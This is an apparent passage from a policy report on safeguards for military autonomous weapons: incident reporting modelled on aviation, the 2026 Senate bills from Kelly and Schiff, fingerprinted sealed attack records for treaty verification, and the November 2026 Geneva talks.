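American civil aviation had the same problem. On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

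The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report, and they issue alerts about urgent dangers. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports. They reveal problems that nobody was looking for, but they do not show how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report.

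In a military version, reports would have to go to someone outside the unit's chain of command and outside the office that bought the weapon. They would have to be secret, because an enemy could use them to learn how to confuse the drone, but secrecy would make it harder to warn allies and suppliers. Nobody is on board a drone, and the people it almost hits may not notice, so many near misses would have no witness. Some reports would therefore have to come from the drone's own records.

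The US military already gives some protection to people who admit mistakes. After a serious accident, its safety investigators can promise confidentiality to witnesses, and sometimes to the manufacturer, to learn the cause quickly. A separate investigation collects evidence for discipline and lawsuits. This separation helps protect other soldiers, but the families of those killed may never see the frankest account of what happened.

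### What senators proposed in 2026

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of these safeguards into its draft of the defence bill. According to Liang, its framework would require ways for people to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or stop them. The weapons would need "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" and records of target selection data and logic. The committee also wanted a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not hostile to these weapons.

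O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the committee also took substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. The original bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), shows how such a repository could work. The repository would cover cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, even if the attack never took place. Its procedures would follow aviation's reporting systems, and operators could report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal. The Pentagon would also have to share the findings internally, so a purchasing office could learn that a supplier's drone had failed in another service.

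The stop controls in Kelly's bill are weaker. Each applies only "when appropriate given system design", so an integrator could design a drone without a radio link and argue that a stop command was not appropriate. The bill also calls for manual control when an enemy is jamming the weapon, but a distant operator cannot provide it through a jammed link. For small drones, a rule about what the weapon must do when no operator can reach it would be more useful.

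Kelly's proposal went further on approval. The director of the operational test office would have to certify any autonomous weapon that can work without human supervision before it entered service, and the office would have to see new tests after any significant software update. That would give the office a veto it lacks today. But the office has lost most of its staff, and an army that updated its drones every two weeks would need certification often unless "significant" excluded most updates.

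Adam Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, or HALO Act, in the U.S. Senate on 8 June. It would require the Pentagon to identify a commander who is accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much the AI contributed. The accountable commander would be the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, which would make it harder to shift blame to a lieutenant. But a general cannot personally exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over hundreds of drone attacks a day. The general would have to approve classes of attack in advance, and would therefore have a reason to ask first what the tests had covered.

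Schiff's bill would require records of target selection, decision logic and human actions, detailed enough for a later review. Neither his bill nor Kelly's specifically requires fingerprints or an outside holder for those records. Schiff would put the test office's director in charge of the incident repository, which is better than Kelly's choice of the defense secretary, because the secretary is also responsible for how fast weapons reach the troops. Kelly's bill has the better list of incidents, since it includes near misses, which Schiff's doesn't mention.

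The HALO Act also has a lost-link rule for armed drones and other uncrewed weapons. If communications fail, the weapon must not select and engage individual targets, specific groups, or classes or types of target that an authorised operator has not already selected. The rule leaves it unclear whether the drone in the valley may continue. It could be read as allowing the drone to continue because the squad selected a type of vehicle, or as requiring it to stop because nobody selected the particular vehicle it finds. The first reading would permit the attack on the squad's own carrier, and the second would let an enemy with a jammer protect every tank in the valley. Congress would have to choose between them, or let commanders choose according to where their troops are.

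The bill's exemptions deal better with missile defence. A system that intercepts incoming missiles too fast for a person to approve each shot is exempt from the rules on records and stop controls, but only if death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. After Patriots killed three airmen in 2003, the Army would find it hard to argue that a Patriot in automatic mode meets that condition where friendly aircraft are flying.

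For weapons already in service, Schiff proposed a review within about a year of the law's passage. The Pentagon would have to stop using any weapon it could not certify as compliant, although its plan for repairing the weapon could include a justification for continued use. Having to withdraw a weapon immediately could lead to deaths during a war, and it would give officials a strong reason to certify a doubtful weapon, particularly if they had no replacement.

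### What reached the final bill

According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, negotiators built the final defence bill from the Senate committee's draft and the version the House had passed. The framework was therefore in one of the two, but it is not yet clear whether any of it survived in the text released on 8 December.

The section titles that the U.S. House of Representatives published for procurement and for research and testing do not mention the framework or an incident repository. They include "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed boats and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. This is weak evidence that negotiators dropped the framework, because it could be in a later part of the bill. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged Congress to include "robust guardrails"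 in the final bill.

Even if the framework becomes law, the Pentagon will still have to decide what counts as an incident and who reads the reports.

### Why software is hard to inspect

All of these safeguards depend on a government wanting to find faults in its own weapons. An army might test more carefully if it had a way to confirm that its rivals were doing the same.

Under New START, a nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year and count missiles and warheads. Counting drones may not show which ones wait for a person to approve each attack, because those that do can look identical to those that don't. The difference may be one software setting, which a technician can change in minutes after the inspectors leave.

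Inspectors could ask to read the code, but they would need proof that the same code was running on every drone in the fleet. They also could not tell how a vision model would behave in snow by reading the millions of numbers in it. The inspected country would have good reason to refuse, because a rival that had the model could design camouflage to fool it.

### Sealed records of each attack

Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, suggested a way around this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and asked how a country could prove that a person had decided on each attack by its remotely controlled weapons. They proposed that inspectors check what happened in particular attacks instead of what the software can do.

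For each attack, the weapon and its control station would record what the operator saw and did. The country would keep this record secret and send only its digital fingerprint to an international treaty organisation. If inspectors later had questions about an attack, the country would give them the record, and they would recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one the country had sent. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since then. If the fingerprints differed, the country would have to explain why.

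Suppose a country makes 10,000 attacks in a war, and 200 of them lack the human decision that the treaty requires. Inspectors who open the records of 100 attacks at random have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, without seeing the other 9,900 records. If the country chooses which 100 to open, the inspectors will probably find none.

The first objection is secrecy, because an opened record could reveal how good the country's cameras are and how its troops operate. Waiting several years to open records would make this less damaging but let violations continue for longer. The number of fingerprints could also reveal how many attacks took place. The country could avoid that by repeatedly combining each day's fingerprints in pairs until only one was left to send. To open one record out of 1,000, it would reveal that record and about ten fingerprints. It would also have to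 add a long random number to each record before calculating the fingerprint, or inspectors might guess the contents of a short record by trying every likely date and place.

A country could also keep records selectively. If it never records the 200 forbidden attacks, random checks will not find them. Inspectors would have to compare the fingerprints with outside evidence, such as wreckage, satellite images and witnesses. A crater with no matching fingerprint would look suspicious, but a crashed drone could also have left it, and both sides may deny responsibility. A country could also fake a record before sending the fingerprint, for instance by having a soldier press a button after the drone had chosen its target, and the fingerprint would then match the fake record.

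The third objection, that a country can change its software quickly, is the hardest to answer. Accurate records of earlier versions, however many there are, don't prove anything about the version a country installs next. A country could follow the treaty for years and then remove the need for human approval on the first day of a major war. Sealed records would still show who broke the rules first, provided the country kept making them.

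The proposal tests for human control, but a weapon under human control can still be unreliable. The same records would also show attacks on friendly vehicles, but no army wants a rival to know when its weapons fail. Sealed records would therefore be more useful for safety within one country, or between allies whose troops fight beside each other's drones. An ally has a strong interest in such a check, as Britain did after an American battery shot down its Tornado.

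### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts particular weapons. On 21 November 2026, they agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules. They gave themselves two years to write a text but did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report published by The News International.

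News reports differed on whether this was progress. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) presented it as a postponement to 2028 after Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations. The News International reported that a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse. Both judgments are fair, since governments now have a text to write but no instruction to write a treaty.

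About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign and wanted negotiators to finish a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's report. The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement. China's position has depended heavily on definitions. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, it described the weapons of concern as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, which would exclude a drone with a working stop command.

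Governments have not yet written the text, so nobody knows what it will require on testing and reliability. Earlier documents from the talks were brief on both. In 2019 governments agreed that risk assessment and mitigation should be part of designing, testing and deploying weapons that use these technologies. In 2023 their experts added that states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and that they should train operators.

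In 2023 the United States launched a separate, non-binding declaration on military AI that covers testing in more detail, and dozens of countries endorsed it. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These documents set no acceptable failure rate or minimum number of trials, and they give outsiders no right to see the test results.

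The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block any clause that would let inspectors open its records.
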